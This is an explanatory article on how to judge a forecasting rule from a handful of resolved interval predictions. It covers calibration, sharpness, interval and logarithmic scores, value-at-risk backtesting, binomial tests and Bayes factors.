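# How to judge a forecasting method from a handful of resolved personal predictions

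## Forecasting rules, intervals and resolved predictions

A friend has made five predictions using a rule of thumb, says that all five came true, and now offers a sixth. How much should the first five count? This is a question in forecast evaluation, which meteorologists and statisticians have studied for more than a century, mostly using long runs of forecasts. Someone with a personal rule has only a handful, as do most people who make public predictions about elections, wars or the arrival of advanced AI. These people also ask for trust based on the predictions that came true.

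A *forecasting rule* is any repeatable way of making a prediction from what is known now. It can be a formula or a habit of judgement. Someone who always doubles a builder's quote has a forecasting rule, even if they have never thought of it as one.

An *interval forecast* is a range and the chance that the outcome will fall inside it. For example, there is an 80% chance that the plumber will come between ten and noon. The 80% is the *stated level*. If the plumber comes at 11:15, the forecast is a *hit*, and if the plumber comes at 12:30, it is a *miss*.

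In ordinary talk, people leave out the stated level or express it in words. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasters, gave an example in *Guessing Games*, a Hidden Brain broadcast interview, of a pundit who says there is a "distinct possibility" of an invasion. When researchers ask people to put a number on that phrase, the answers range from about 20% to 80%. The pundit can therefore take credit if the invasion happens and avoid blame if it doesn't.

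Hurricane maps do better because their forecast areas have a stated level of two-thirds. According to the US National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* (2026), the Center draws the cone by placing circles along a storm's forecast track. It sizes each circle so that two-thirds of its own forecast errors over the previous five years would fall inside. In the Atlantic, the 2026 circle has a radius of 39 nautical miles one day ahead and 200 nautical miles five days ahead. The circles follow the same logic as intervals, though they cover areas on a map rather than ranges on a line. The storm's centre should end up outside a given circle about one time in three, so the edge of the cone is not the edge of the danger.

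*Coverage* is the long-run share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals. If a plumbing firm makes 500 visits a year and about 400 of them fall within the promised window year after year, its coverage is 80%. A forecaster is *calibrated* when coverage equals the stated level. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) calls forecasts overconfident when their intervals are too narrow and contain less than the stated share of outcomes, and underconfident or conservative when their intervals are too wide and contain more.

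Underconfidence is easy to overlook because it looks like success. A calibrated forecaster who gives 80% intervals should miss about one time in five, so a friend who gave them for years and never missed would be badly calibrated. Intervals that are too narrow are more common. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warned that even statisticians tend to make this mistake, because a method often forecasts new cases less accurately than its fit to old ones suggests.

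### What one outcome can show

A single outcome can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. A few days before the 2016 US presidential election, someone asked the website AskPhilosophers whether a person who gave Donald Trump a 99% chance of winning would be wrong if Hillary Clinton won. The philosopher Allen Stairs (2016) replied that this does not follow, because "very probably not" is compatible with "it happened". In an earlier answer, Stairs (2013) had accepted the stronger claim that every one of the election analyst Nate Silver's projections could have failed without any fault in Silver's methods.

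A hit is no more decisive than a miss. An outcome will sometimes fall inside an 80% interval if the true chance of that is 30%, and nearly always if it is 99%. Thorarinsdottir (2021) says in the lecture slides *Forecast evaluation I* that one pair of forecast and outcome is not enough to assess calibration, and that even with many pairs the aim is to detect miscalibration, not to prove calibration.

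Results still matter, and Stairs added that none of this makes it reasonable to ignore probabilities. One miss at a stated level of 80% is little evidence against a method, but a long run of misses is hard to attribute to bad luck. The binomial test calculates how unlikely such a run would be if the stated level were accurate.

### Why width matters

Anyone can score hits by giving wide enough intervals. "The plumber will come some time before Christmas" is almost certain to come true, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to stay in this morning. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of how well language models forecast quantities, gives the extreme case of a model that always answers with the range from minus infinity to plus infinity and so has perfect coverage.

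Intervals should therefore also be judged on a second quality, *sharpness*, which is how narrow they are. A two-hour window is sharper than a whole day. The National Hurricane Center (2026) reported that its Atlantic cone for the 2026 season would be about 4–8% smaller than in 2025. The radius five days ahead fell from 213 nautical miles to 200. Lowering the stated level would also have shrunk the cone, but the level stayed at two-thirds, so the gain in sharpness came from smaller errors. The Center is also testing a cone with a stated level of 90%, which has to be wider, other things being equal.

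Narrowness alone does not make a forecast good, though. A forecast that puts all its probability on one number is perfectly sharp but, as *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) points out, probably badly calibrated.

The standard rule for combining the two qualities, from Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery's *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007), is to make forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. They note that calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts. The width of a friend's intervals can therefore be checked before any outcome is known.

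To show why calibration is not enough, Gneiting and colleagues ran a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round the computer drew a random number, representing the current state of the weather, and then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on that number, with a variance of 1. An "ideal" forecaster sees the current state and forecasts exactly that curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the current state and always issues the same curve, centred on zero with a variance of 2, which is how outcomes are spread over the long run. The usual check of calibration is a histogram of where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution. It should be flat, and it was essentially flat for both forecasters. The ideal forecaster's 80% intervals are about 2.56 units wide and the climatological forecaster's about 3.62, but both catch 80% of outcomes, so counting hits cannot show that the ideal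 forecaster knows more.

One remedy is the *interval score*, which adds the width of the interval to a penalty proportional to how far outside it the outcome fell. Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance. Suppose one forecast says a plumber will arrive between ten and noon, and another says between eight in the morning and six in the evening. If the plumber arrives at eleven, both forecasts are hits and score 2 and 10, their widths in hours. If the plumber arrives at 12:30, the narrow window misses by half an hour and scores 2 + 5 = 7, which is still better than the wide window's 10. If the plumber arrives at one o'clock, the narrow window scores 12 and the wide one is better. Calculating these scores requires the interval's endpoints and the outcome, so a record of hits and misses alone is not enough.

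Intervals can also have the right coverage on average and still be useless. Suppose a firm advertises 80% coverage, and it promises "some time this year" for four visits out of five and a one-second window for the fifth. Its coverage is about 80%, but no customer learns anything useful. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) sets out a stricter standard, *auto-calibration*, which rules this out. It requires that, among the occasions when the forecaster gives a particular interval, the outcome falls inside it at the stated rate. The difference matters for the friend's sixth prediction, which might be much narrower than the other five.

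### Who rules, and against what rival

A *resolved prediction* is one whose outcome is known and which someone has ruled a hit or a miss. The ruling is usually easy for a small prediction, such as that a plumber will arrive by noon, though even this is unclear if the plumber turns up at 11:58 and leaves at once to fetch a part. Larger predictions can be much harder to rule on. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* discusses a forecast from 1964 that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet's predecessors were growing from the late 1960s on, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or millions or billions. A forecaster's *record* is the full list of their resolved predictions, so it depends on these rulings.

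Even if the rulings are fair, how far a result should change anyone's mind depends on what else could have produced it. The *rival* is the other forecast or hypothesis with which someone compares the rule. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. An improbable result counts against a hypothesis only if some rival makes that result more probable. Nautilus' *How to improve political forecasts* illustrates this with twenty tosses of a fair coin. Twenty heads in a row has a probability of about one in a million, and so does any particular mixed sequence of heads and tails. Only the run of heads makes people suspect the coin, because a two-headed coin would make that result certain, while the mixed sequence has no such obvious alternative explanation.

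*Prior odds* are the odds that someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* uses the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor should consider how common each disorder is among similar patients before reading the test. Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016) gives numbers for a similar case. There is one sick patient for every four healthy ones, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 3 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 3 to 4 after a positive test, or a probability of about 43%, so a patient who tests positive is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

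A test that came back positive for 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy would leave the patient in the same position, since only the ratio matters. If the friend's intervals were so wide that blind guessing would have scored the same hits, the hits were about equally probable with or without a good rule. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the odds barely change.

### Five intervals, five hits

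The friend's report can now be put in these terms:

The record consists of five interval forecasts, each with a stated level of 80%, and all five were hits. The forecaster is the only source for this record.

The friend has not said how wide the intervals were. There may also have been other predictions, perhaps four that went badly and were forgotten, or one that is still "too early to call". It is unclear who judged the outcomes, but it was probably the friend, after the event, using whatever reading of the prediction then seemed natural.

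The five outcomes may also have had a common cause. If all five predictions were about house prices in neighbouring towns over the same year, one quiet year could produce all five hits. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, work through this problem for elections, where a forecaster calls dozens of states on one night and the errors tend to go in the same direction. Such results provide fewer "effective observations" than their number suggests. In the simple case where every pair of results within one election has the same correlation ρ, their formula implies that five results count as 5 / (1 + 4ρ) independent ones. That is five with no correlation, about 1.7 with a correlation of 0.5, and one with perfect correlation. Bosse and colleagues think the problem is common enough that they advise against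 formal tests of calibration in most applied work.

People tend to judge records like this one in one of four ways. Some count the hits and ask whether five out of five fits a stated level of 80%. Others compare each result with what a sensible person without the rule would have predicted in the same case. A stricter group accepts only predictions fixed in advance, so they would first ask to see what the friend wrote down and when. The last group puts little weight on the five results and asks why the rule should work at all, and whether those reasons hold for the sixth case.

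## The first view: count how often the intervals contain the outcome

Someone who gives 80% intervals is claiming that about 80% of them will contain the outcome, and anyone can check that claim by counting. The person counting doesn't need to understand the forecasting method or find it sensible, so the same check works for an astrologer and an economist.

Counting is most useful when the two sides have reason to distrust each other, as banks and their regulators do. A bank with a large trading business calculates its *value-at-risk*, a loss it should exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1%. Each figure is an interval forecast with one open end, because it gives a 99% chance that the day's result will be better than that loss. The bank has a motive to be optimistic, because it uses its own model and a lower figure lets it set aside less capital. Regulators responded by counting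 the misses. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005), written for the Federal Reserve, describes the scheme. A bank with four misses or fewer in 250 trading days kept the lowest multiplier on its capital requirement. More misses raised the multiplier, and at ten the regulator judged the model inaccurate and the bank had to improve it immediately.

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, turned this kind of count into a formal test that compares the share of misses with the promised share. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, note that a bank stating its value-at-risk promises only how often losses will exceed that figure, not how large those losses will be. The count therefore tests exactly what the bank promised, and an outsider can run the test with only the sequence of hits and misses.

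### The binomial test on five results

The binomial test assumes that each of the friend's five intervals has the promised 80% chance of containing the outcome. If the results are independent, the chance of five hits is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The chance of exactly four is 41%, because the single miss can be any of the five intervals. The chance of three hits is 20%, of two 5%, and of one or none less than 1%.

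The tester then takes the probability of the actual result and adds the probabilities of any results more extreme in the same direction. If the total is below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 5%, the tester rejects the claim of calibration. No result is higher than five out of five, so the total here is the probability that a calibrated rule gets all five, which is 33%, and the friend passes.

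This 33% is the chance of a perfect record if the friend is calibrated, not the chance that the friend is calibrated. An underconfident friend with 95% coverage would have a perfect record 77% of the time.

Suppose the friend had reported three hits instead. Three out of five is 60%, which sounds well short of 80%, but a calibrated rule gets three hits or fewer 26% of the time. Kupiec's test leads to the same verdict. For n results with m misses and a promised miss rate of q, his statistic is

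2 × [ m ln( (m/n) / q ) + (n − m) ln( (1 − m/n) / (1 − q) ) ]

The statistic is zero when the share of misses equals the promised share, and it grows as the difference between them increases. Two misses in five against a promised 20% give about 1.05, well below the usual rejection threshold of 3.84. The formula can't be used as written for the friend's actual record because, with no misses, it contains the logarithm of zero. Campbell mentions an alternative that avoids this by using a bell curve approximation, but the approximation is poor with only five results. It gives a 13% chance of a perfect record instead of 33%. The exact binomial calculation is better and is easy to do by hand.

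The same arithmetic can show which coverages could plausibly have produced the record. If the true coverage is c, the chance of five hits out of five is c^5, which falls to 5% when c is 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%. This is the exact one-sided 95% lower bound on the friend's coverage, because any lower coverage would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time. Ten hits out of ten raise the bound only to 74%, which is still below the stated 80%. Three hits out of five leave even more uncertainty, with an exact two-sided 95% range of about 15% to 95%.

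Statisticians disagree about the best way to calculate such ranges. Hofer and Held (2022), in *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score*, count more than 55 methods. The exact method, due to Clopper and Pearson, gives cautious ranges. Wilson's method, which did well in their comparison, would put the friend's lower bound at about 65%. They warn against the common Wald method because its range has zero width when there are no misses, so it would put the friend's coverage at exactly 100%.

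### Why passing means little

A test's *power* is the chance that it will detect a bad rule. With five results, a test for overconfidence at the 5% threshold can reject the rule only if the friend gets at most one hit, because a calibrated forecaster would get two or fewer 5.8% of the time. The table gives the test's power for rules that all claim 80% coverage but differ in their true coverage.

| True coverage | Chance of five hits | Chance that the tester rejects |
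|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.7% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% | 9% |
| 50% | 3% | 19% |
| 40% | 1% | 34% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 53% |

With five predictions, a rule whose "80%" intervals catch only half the outcomes still passes the test four times in five. Five predictions also can't show that intervals are too wide, because a calibrated forecaster gets the best possible record, five hits, a third of the time. Showing that would take at least fourteen hits in a row.

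Banks have the same trouble even though they have far more data. Kupiec considered a bank that claims its losses will exceed a stated amount on 1% of days, when they actually exceed it on 3%. With a threshold of eight misses in a year of daily results, a regulator would catch this bank only 65% of the time. Two years of results raise the figure to about 90%.

Engineers now use similar checks on weather models and robots. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, wants each check to end in a pass or fail. He simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster and plotted the observed coverage at every stated level. With ten forecasts the curves "fluctuate wildly", and the forecaster can look overconfident or underconfident by luck. One of his checks covers all stated levels at once. To allow for luck, it lets observed coverage fall short of the stated level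 by up to √(ln 20 / 2N), where N is the number of forecasts. This allowance is 12 percentage points for 100 forecasts and 55 points for five, so a forecaster could pass with only two of five 80% intervals containing the outcome.

Very long records cause the opposite problem, because with enough data a test will eventually reject a model that is off by a trivial amount. Valentin therefore adds a tolerance, typically one to five percentage points. Testing many stated levels separately also raises the risk of a false alarm, as does repeating a test after each new result. With a calibrated forecaster, at least one of ten independent tests at the 5% threshold would reject about 40% of the time.

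Some of Valentin's checks reject a method only for overconfidence. This suits a robot near a cliff, because a robot that overstates its uncertainty keeps further from the edge. It suits the friend less well, because such a check would never reject a method whose intervals contain the outcome only because they are wide.

A small number of cases can also affect the rule itself, if the friend used past errors to decide how wide to make the intervals. *Conformal prediction*, a popular method that does this, guarantees a certain coverage on average over all the datasets that someone might have collected. But Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* that intervals built from one small dataset often have lower coverage. Suppose the friend looks at nine past errors and makes future intervals just wide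 enough to have caught eight of them. Coverage is then 80% on average, but the friend's own coverage has about a one in five chance of being below 70%. The friend would have claimed 80% in good faith, and five results would almost never reveal the shortfall.

### Misses that come in runs

A plumbing firm might keep 80% of its appointments over the year but miss nearly all of them during cold spells, when pipes burst. If it tells every customer there is an 80% chance it will show up, its overall coverage is right, but its forecast is bad for anyone who calls during a freeze.

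Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, complained that most earlier work tested only overall coverage. He also required misses to be independent of each other. If a miss today makes a miss tomorrow more likely, the forecaster should have widened tomorrow's interval. Diebold (2018), in *Peter Christoffersen and Forecast Evaluation*, treats this as a case of what he calls the golden rule of forecast evaluation, that nobody should be able to forecast the errors of an optimal forecast.

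Christoffersen's test for independence compares the miss rate right after a miss with the miss rate at other times. Campbell gives the example of a bank that has promised a miss rate of 5%. It misses on 20% of the days that follow a miss and on 4.2% of the others. Its overall miss rate is still 5%, so the total count doesn't reveal the problem. With a year of daily data, the test detects it 56% of the time.

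Christoffersen and Pelletier cite a study of six large US banks whose misses were large and appeared to cluster in time and across banks, although the banks looked cautious because they had fewer misses than they had promised. Such clusters are especially dangerous because several large losses in quick succession can bankrupt a bank. The original test compares only neighbouring days and can overlook looser clusters, so Christoffersen and Pelletier devised another based on the gaps between misses.

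Five results are too few to test whether misses are independent. Misses can cluster only if there are at least two. Two misses can fall in ten orders, and they are next to each other in four of these, so this would happen 40% of the time by chance. No other number of misses in five results allows more than ten orders. If the misses are independent, all the orders for a given number of misses are equally likely, so even the most suspicious one has at least a 10% chance, and a tester using the 5% threshold could never reject independence.

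The requirement also needs adjusting when forecasts overlap. If the friend makes a new one-year forecast every month, a single shock can make several in a row miss even if the rule is sound.

### Width and the interval score

The main objection to counting is that it ignores how wide the intervals are. If the friend's five hits came from very wide intervals, counting more predictions would not fix this, because a longer record would only contain more hits.

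One might try awarding a point for each hit and subtracting a penalty for width, say one point for every £10,000. A forecaster whose 80% intervals are £12,000 wide and contain the outcome 80% of the time would then average 0.8 minus 1.2, or −0.4 points. A forecaster who names a single figure each time would almost never score a hit but would have no penalty, and so would average about zero, which is a better score. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) discusses this problem as Casella's paradox.

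The interval score, used earlier for the plumber's arrival times, avoids the paradox because its penalty grows with the size of the miss. Robert Winkler proposed it in 1972. To write it as a formula, call the lower and upper ends of the interval l and u, the outcome y, and let α be 1 minus the stated level. The score is then

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l

(u − l) if y is inside the interval

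(u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u

For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so the multiplier 2/α is 10, as in the plumber example. Suppose Ann and Ben forecast the final bill for a new kitchen. Ann's 80% interval is £18,000 to £22,000 and Ben's is £10,000 to £30,000. The bill comes to £23,000. Ann's interval misses by £1,000, so she scores its width plus ten times the miss, which is 4,000 + 10 × 1,000 = 14,000. Ben's interval contains the bill, so he scores just its width, 20,000. Lower scores are better, so Ann wins, although Ben would be ahead on a count of hits.

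The multiplier gives Ann a reason to be honest. If she raises the top of her interval by £1, she adds £1 to the width but cuts the penalty by £10 if the bill comes in above it. This is worth doing as long as she thinks the chance of such a bill is more than 10%. The bottom of the interval works the same way, so her best choice is the interval that she believes leaves a 10% chance on each side, which is her honest 80% interval. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a score *proper* if forecasters can't expect to improve it by misstating their beliefs. The paper, published in a journal in 2007, did much to establish the interval score. Recent forecasting competitions have used the score, as has the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions during the pandemic.

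The score accounts for width, but five results are still no more informative than they were. Suppose Ann and Ben forecast five such bills with intervals of the same widths as before. Ben has five hits and a total of 100,000. Ann has four hits and one miss by £8,000, and her total is also 100,000. She would rank above Ben if her miss had been slightly smaller and below him if it had been slightly larger, so the ranking depends on a single bill. The friend's predictions may also be in different units, such as pounds and days, which can't sensibly be added together. Askanazi and colleagues leave open how to compare widths across quantities measured on different scales.

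Askanazi and colleagues also found a problem that remains with any amount of data. They imagine a researcher comparing two long series of intervals with the same stated level, without knowing how each forecaster divided the remaining probability above and below the interval. If both series have the right coverage and independent misses, the usual advice is to prefer the shorter intervals. If either is miscalibrated, the researcher has to weigh width against coverage, and they concluded that this problem is "difficult, and perhaps unsolvable".

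Their example uses a quantity that is usually close to zero but occasionally much larger. One forecaster gives the shortest interval with 75% coverage, as asked. It starts at zero and is 0.13 wide, so all its misses are on the high side. The other gives an interval that is 0.19 wide and covers only 70%, yet gets the better average score, 0.26 against 0.29. This is because the interval score is best on average for intervals with an equal chance of a miss on each side, while the first forecaster was aiming for the shortest interval.

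Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, then proved that, in practically relevant settings, no score can reliably reward forecasters for giving the shortest interval with the stated coverage. For intervals that leave an equal chance on each side, they showed that the interval score is essentially the only choice that treats both sides alike and doesn't depend on where the scale starts. Askanazi and colleagues would prefer forecasters to state a full probability distribution instead of an interval. For a friend with a rule of thumb, it is simpler to agree beforehand that an 80% interval leaves 10% on each side. Five results are too few to show the difference between 0.26 and 0.29 in any case.

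An interval score also means little unless it is compared with what somebody without the forecaster's rule would have scored on the same outcome. Ann's 14,000 is impressive if kitchen bills vary by tens of thousands of pounds, but poor if every kitchen on her street has cost about £23,000.

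## The second view: weigh each result against a rival forecast

Five hits out of five would be unsurprising if the friend's coverage were 80%, and even less surprising if it were 95%. People who take the second view, many of them Bayesian statisticians, think a result can only be evidence for one hypothesis against another, as in this comparison.

*Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019) credits the rule behind this view to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who set it out in 1965 as the *law of likelihood*. Results support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly they do so.

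The American statistician Leonard Savage made the case for this approach in a 1959 London lecture, published in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962). Data, he said, "tell us only how to modify our opinions". He also defended the *likelihood principle*, under which all the evidence in an experiment lies in how the probability of the actual results changes from one hypothesis to the next. If six out of a hundred flies have red eyes, the evidence is the same whether the experimenter planned to catch a hundred flies or to stop at the sixth red-eyed one. The binomial test violates this principle because it adds in the probabilities of more extreme results that never happened.

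Morey, Romeijn and Rouder make a related complaint about significance tests in general. Statisticians designed these tests for making decisions, such as whether to reject a hypothesis, but researchers usually want to know how strong their evidence is.

### What a hit and a miss are worth

Let c be the coverage that the friend claims and r the coverage that the same intervals have according to the rival hypothesis. A hit has probability c under the claim and r under the rival, so it multiplies the odds on the claim by c/r. A miss multiplies them by (1 − c)/(1 − r). If the results are independent, a record of h hits and m misses has a likelihood ratio of

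(c/r)^h × ((1 − c)/(1 − r))^m

Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the friend's "80%" intervals contain only half the outcomes. A hit then multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% claim by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a miss multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so one miss cancels almost two hits. Five hits multiply the odds by 1.6^5, or about 10.5.

This method has no minimum sample size. Someone who considers 80% and 50% coverage equally likely at the start should put the probability of 80% coverage at 62% after a single hit, or 29% after a single miss. The binomial test could not reject a claim of 80% coverage after one result, because a calibrated forecaster misses the first interval a fifth of the time.

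Suppose instead that the rival hypothesis is that the friend is underconfident and has 95% coverage. Each hit then multiplies the odds in favor of the friend's claim by 0.84, and each miss multiplies them by 4. Five hits give about 0.42, which is evidence of 2.4 to 1 against the claim. The same record therefore supports the claim of 80% coverage over the 50% rival but favors the 95% rival over the claim. One miss among the five would have weakened the evidence against overconfidence, giving a ratio of 2.6 against the 50% rival, but strengthened the evidence against underconfidence, giving a ratio of 2.0 against the 95% rival.

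Multiplying the factors is valid only if the results are independent. If one quiet year in the housing market made all five predictions succeed or fail together, the ratio against the first rival would be 1.6, the same as for a single hit.

### How the prior changes the answer

The likelihood ratio multiplies the prior odds, as in the medical test. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, write this as

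posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The *posterior odds* are the odds after seeing the results. The *Bayes factor* equals the likelihood ratio when each hypothesis gives the results a definite probability, as "80% coverage" and "50% coverage" do.

Suppose a listener thinks that few rules of thumb are as reliable as their users believe, and gives the friend's claim prior odds of 1 to 9 against the 50% rival. Five hits raise the odds to 10.5 to 9, a probability of about 54%. A listener who started at even odds would reach 91%, and one at 1 to 99 would reach about 10%.

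Critics object that this makes the conclusion subjective. Savage accepted that prior probabilities are usually "conspicuously personal and vague". He answered that people with different opinions tend to converge as evidence accumulates, though he warned that they do so unevenly. Five results are too few to produce that convergence here. The listener who started at 1 to 99 would need fifteen hits in a row to pass 90%. The friend can still report the ratio of 10.5 and let each listener supply the prior, which should depend on how similar rules have performed.

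Whether a ratio of 10.5 counts as "strong" evidence depends on the scale. Kass and Raftery present one from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, on which ratios from 10 to 100 are "strong". On their own revised scale, "strong" starts at 20, so the friend's five hits are only "positive" evidence. They offer both scales as rough descriptions and note that the context matters. One author they cite would require posterior odds of at least 1,000 to 1 for guilt before treating forensic evidence alone as conclusive in a criminal trial.

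### What a list of hits and misses leaves out

Ann and Ben both gave 80% intervals for the kitchen bill. Ann's ran from £18,000 to £22,000 and Ben's from £10,000 to £30,000. Suppose this time the bill comes to £21,000. Both 80% intervals contain it, so a list of hits and misses gives no reason to prefer either forecaster. But Ann concentrated her probability near the right answer, in a range a fifth as wide as Ben's.

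Suppose each had in mind a bell curve centred on £20,000, with 80% of its area inside the interval. Ann then gave about a 2.1% chance to the £100 band around £21,000, and Ben gave it about 0.5%. The ratio before rounding is 4.1, so this bill favours Ann's forecast over Ben's by about 4 to 1. Five independent bills like it would favour hers by more than 1,000 to 1, though each would still have five hits.

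The *probability density* is the chance that the outcome falls in a narrow band, divided by the band's width. It is the height of the forecaster's curve at that point. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the density at the actual outcome. Higher is better, although some software reverses the sign. With £100 as the unit, Ann scores −3.87 and Ben −5.28. The difference is 1.41, the natural logarithm of 4.1, which is the ratio of Ann's density to Ben's.

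Scores from several outcomes can be added, as long as each forecast uses only what was known at the time. Kass and Raftery show that the difference between two forecasters' totals is then the logarithm of the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor therefore measures which forecaster predicted the outcomes better, even if neither forecaster's curve is correct. Because a ratio of two densities has no units, the evidence from a kitchen bill can be combined with the evidence from a plumber's arrival time. Interval scores can't sensibly be added in this way, since one would be in pounds and the other in days.

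Bosse and colleagues warn that the logarithmic score penalises overconfidence severely and is sensitive to outliers. If the bill had come to £26,000, Ben's density would have been about 240 times Ann's, enough to cancel her lead from nearly four bills of £21,000. That ratio depends heavily on the far edges of a bell curve that Ann did not specify herself. For a bill of £23,000, the interval score puts Ann ahead, but the logarithmic score puts Ben slightly ahead.

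Even knowing the endpoints of the intervals, nobody could calculate a logarithmic score for the friend's five predictions without guessing how the friend spread the probability inside and outside each interval. A friend who wants credit for sharp forecasts should write down a full distribution next time, or at least several intervals with different stated probabilities.

### Who chooses the rival

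A friend who wants to impress could choose a weak rival. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the friend's "80%" intervals catch only 20% of outcomes. Each hit then multiplies the odds in the friend's favor by 4, and five hits multiply them by 1,024. This only rules out a level of inaccuracy that perhaps nobody suspected.

However, this method requires a rival forecast. In *Sunday Bayes*, Etz quotes the concession that without explicit alternatives "no Bayes factor or posterior probability could be calculated". The binomial test has the advantage of needing only the friend's own claim.

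One solution is to use as the rival the coverage that makes the results most probable. Kupiec's test, the regulators' formula for counting misses, does this. His statistic is twice the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the observed share of misses and the promised share. *Likelihood and Its Applications* (Etz, 2018) makes the more general point, of which this test is one example, that likelihood underlies both Bayesian methods and the more common frequentist ones.

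For five hits out of five, the best-fitting coverage is 100%. It makes the record certain, while the friend's claimed 80% gives it a probability of 33%, so the ratio against the claim can't exceed about 3 to 1, whichever rival coverage is chosen. The ratio in favour of the claim can grow without limit as the rival fits the record worse.

Reporting the ratio for several rivals is fairer, and the table does this for three possible records. Ratios above 1 are evidence for 80% coverage, and ratios below 1 are evidence for the rival.

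| Rival's coverage | Five hits | Four hits, one miss | Three hits, two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5 | 2.6 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0.42 | 2.0 | 9.6 |

A listener can now look up the hypothesis they take seriously. Five hits are some evidence against the suspicion that the friend is badly overconfident, but very little against the suspicion that the true coverage is 70%. They slightly strengthen the suspicion that the intervals are too wide.

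### What if neither hypothesis is true?

A likelihood ratio can strongly favor one of two hypotheses even when both are wrong. Suppose the friend makes 100 predictions and 70 are hits. The ratio favors 80% coverage over 50% by about 224 to 1. Yet a forecaster with true 80% coverage would get 70 hits or fewer only about 1% of the time, so the binomial test would reject the claim of 80%. The test checks that claim on its own, while the ratio shows only that the record fits 80% much better than it fits 50%.

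The statistician George Barnard raised a more general version of this objection in the discussion of Savage's lecture in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. He argued that probabilities must add up to one over all possible explanations, and that nobody can list them all because someone with more imagination may always come up with another. Savage replied that one can complete the list with a catch-all, "something else", and give it a small probability. In his example, someone asked for the melting point of californium may overlook the possibility that it has none, perhaps because it turns straight from solid to gas.

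Barnard was not satisfied, because updating on a result requires its probability under each hypothesis. He asked what the probability of heads is if the truth about a penny is "something else". The friend's record has the same problem. Five reported hits are nearly certain if "something else" means that the friend forgets failures, but if it means that the rule worked only in last year's market, their probability depends on which predictions the friend happened to make.

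Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian at the meeting, thought the objection was a distraction. He said that all probabilities are conditional, and that if somebody proposes a brilliant new hypothesis tomorrow, "of course we bring it in". Egon Pearson suggested that people know this when they start but forget it by the time they reach the answer.

Lindley's reply is logically sound, but Pearson's worry applies to the listener who reached 54%. That figure is the probability that the coverage is 80%, assuming it is either 80% or 50%. The listener could easily repeat it later as the probability that the friend's rule works. Barnard preferred to report likelihood ratios, which give the odds between two named hypotheses but not the odds of either against "the rest of the universe".

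Some Bayesians also borrow from the first view. Kass and Raftery note that many see a use for testing whether a model fits the data at all, since a bad fit can prompt a search for a better model. But in Jeffreys's view, nobody should abandon a model until a better one is available.

### Allowing for every possible coverage

A listener can spread the prior probability over every possible coverage instead of choosing between 80% and 50%. The simplest version treats all values from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The listener then multiplies the probability density at each coverage c by c for every hit and by 1 − c for every miss, and rescales the curve so that its area is one.

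The result is a *beta distribution*, and the method is called *beta-binomial updating*. After h hits and m misses, the average coverage under the new curve is

(h + 1) / (h + m + 2)

This is also the probability that the next interval will be a hit, if the next prediction is like the earlier ones. For five hits out of five, it is 6/7, or about 86%. The probability that the friend's coverage is below x is then x^6, which is 26% for coverage below 80% and 1.6% for coverage below 50%. The five hits have therefore raised the probability that coverage is at least 80% from 20% to 74%.

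The formula works as if the listener had already seen one hit and one miss. Other listeners can start from a different imaginary record, a device that Kass and Raftery credit to the statistician I. J. Good. Someone who expects people to be overconfident might start with six hits and four misses, which gives an average coverage of 60%. Adding the friend's five real hits raises the average to 73%, and the probability that coverage is at least 80% rises from 9% to 30%. Both listeners have become more confident in the friend, but they still disagree about whether the intervals reach their stated level.

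The rival can also be a range of coverages. If every coverage from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the average probability of five hits out of five is 1/6, or about 17%. With exactly 80% coverage, the probability is 33%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 2, compared with 10.5 against the single rival of 50%. On both scales that Kass and Raftery discuss, a ratio of 2 is "not worth more than a bare mention".

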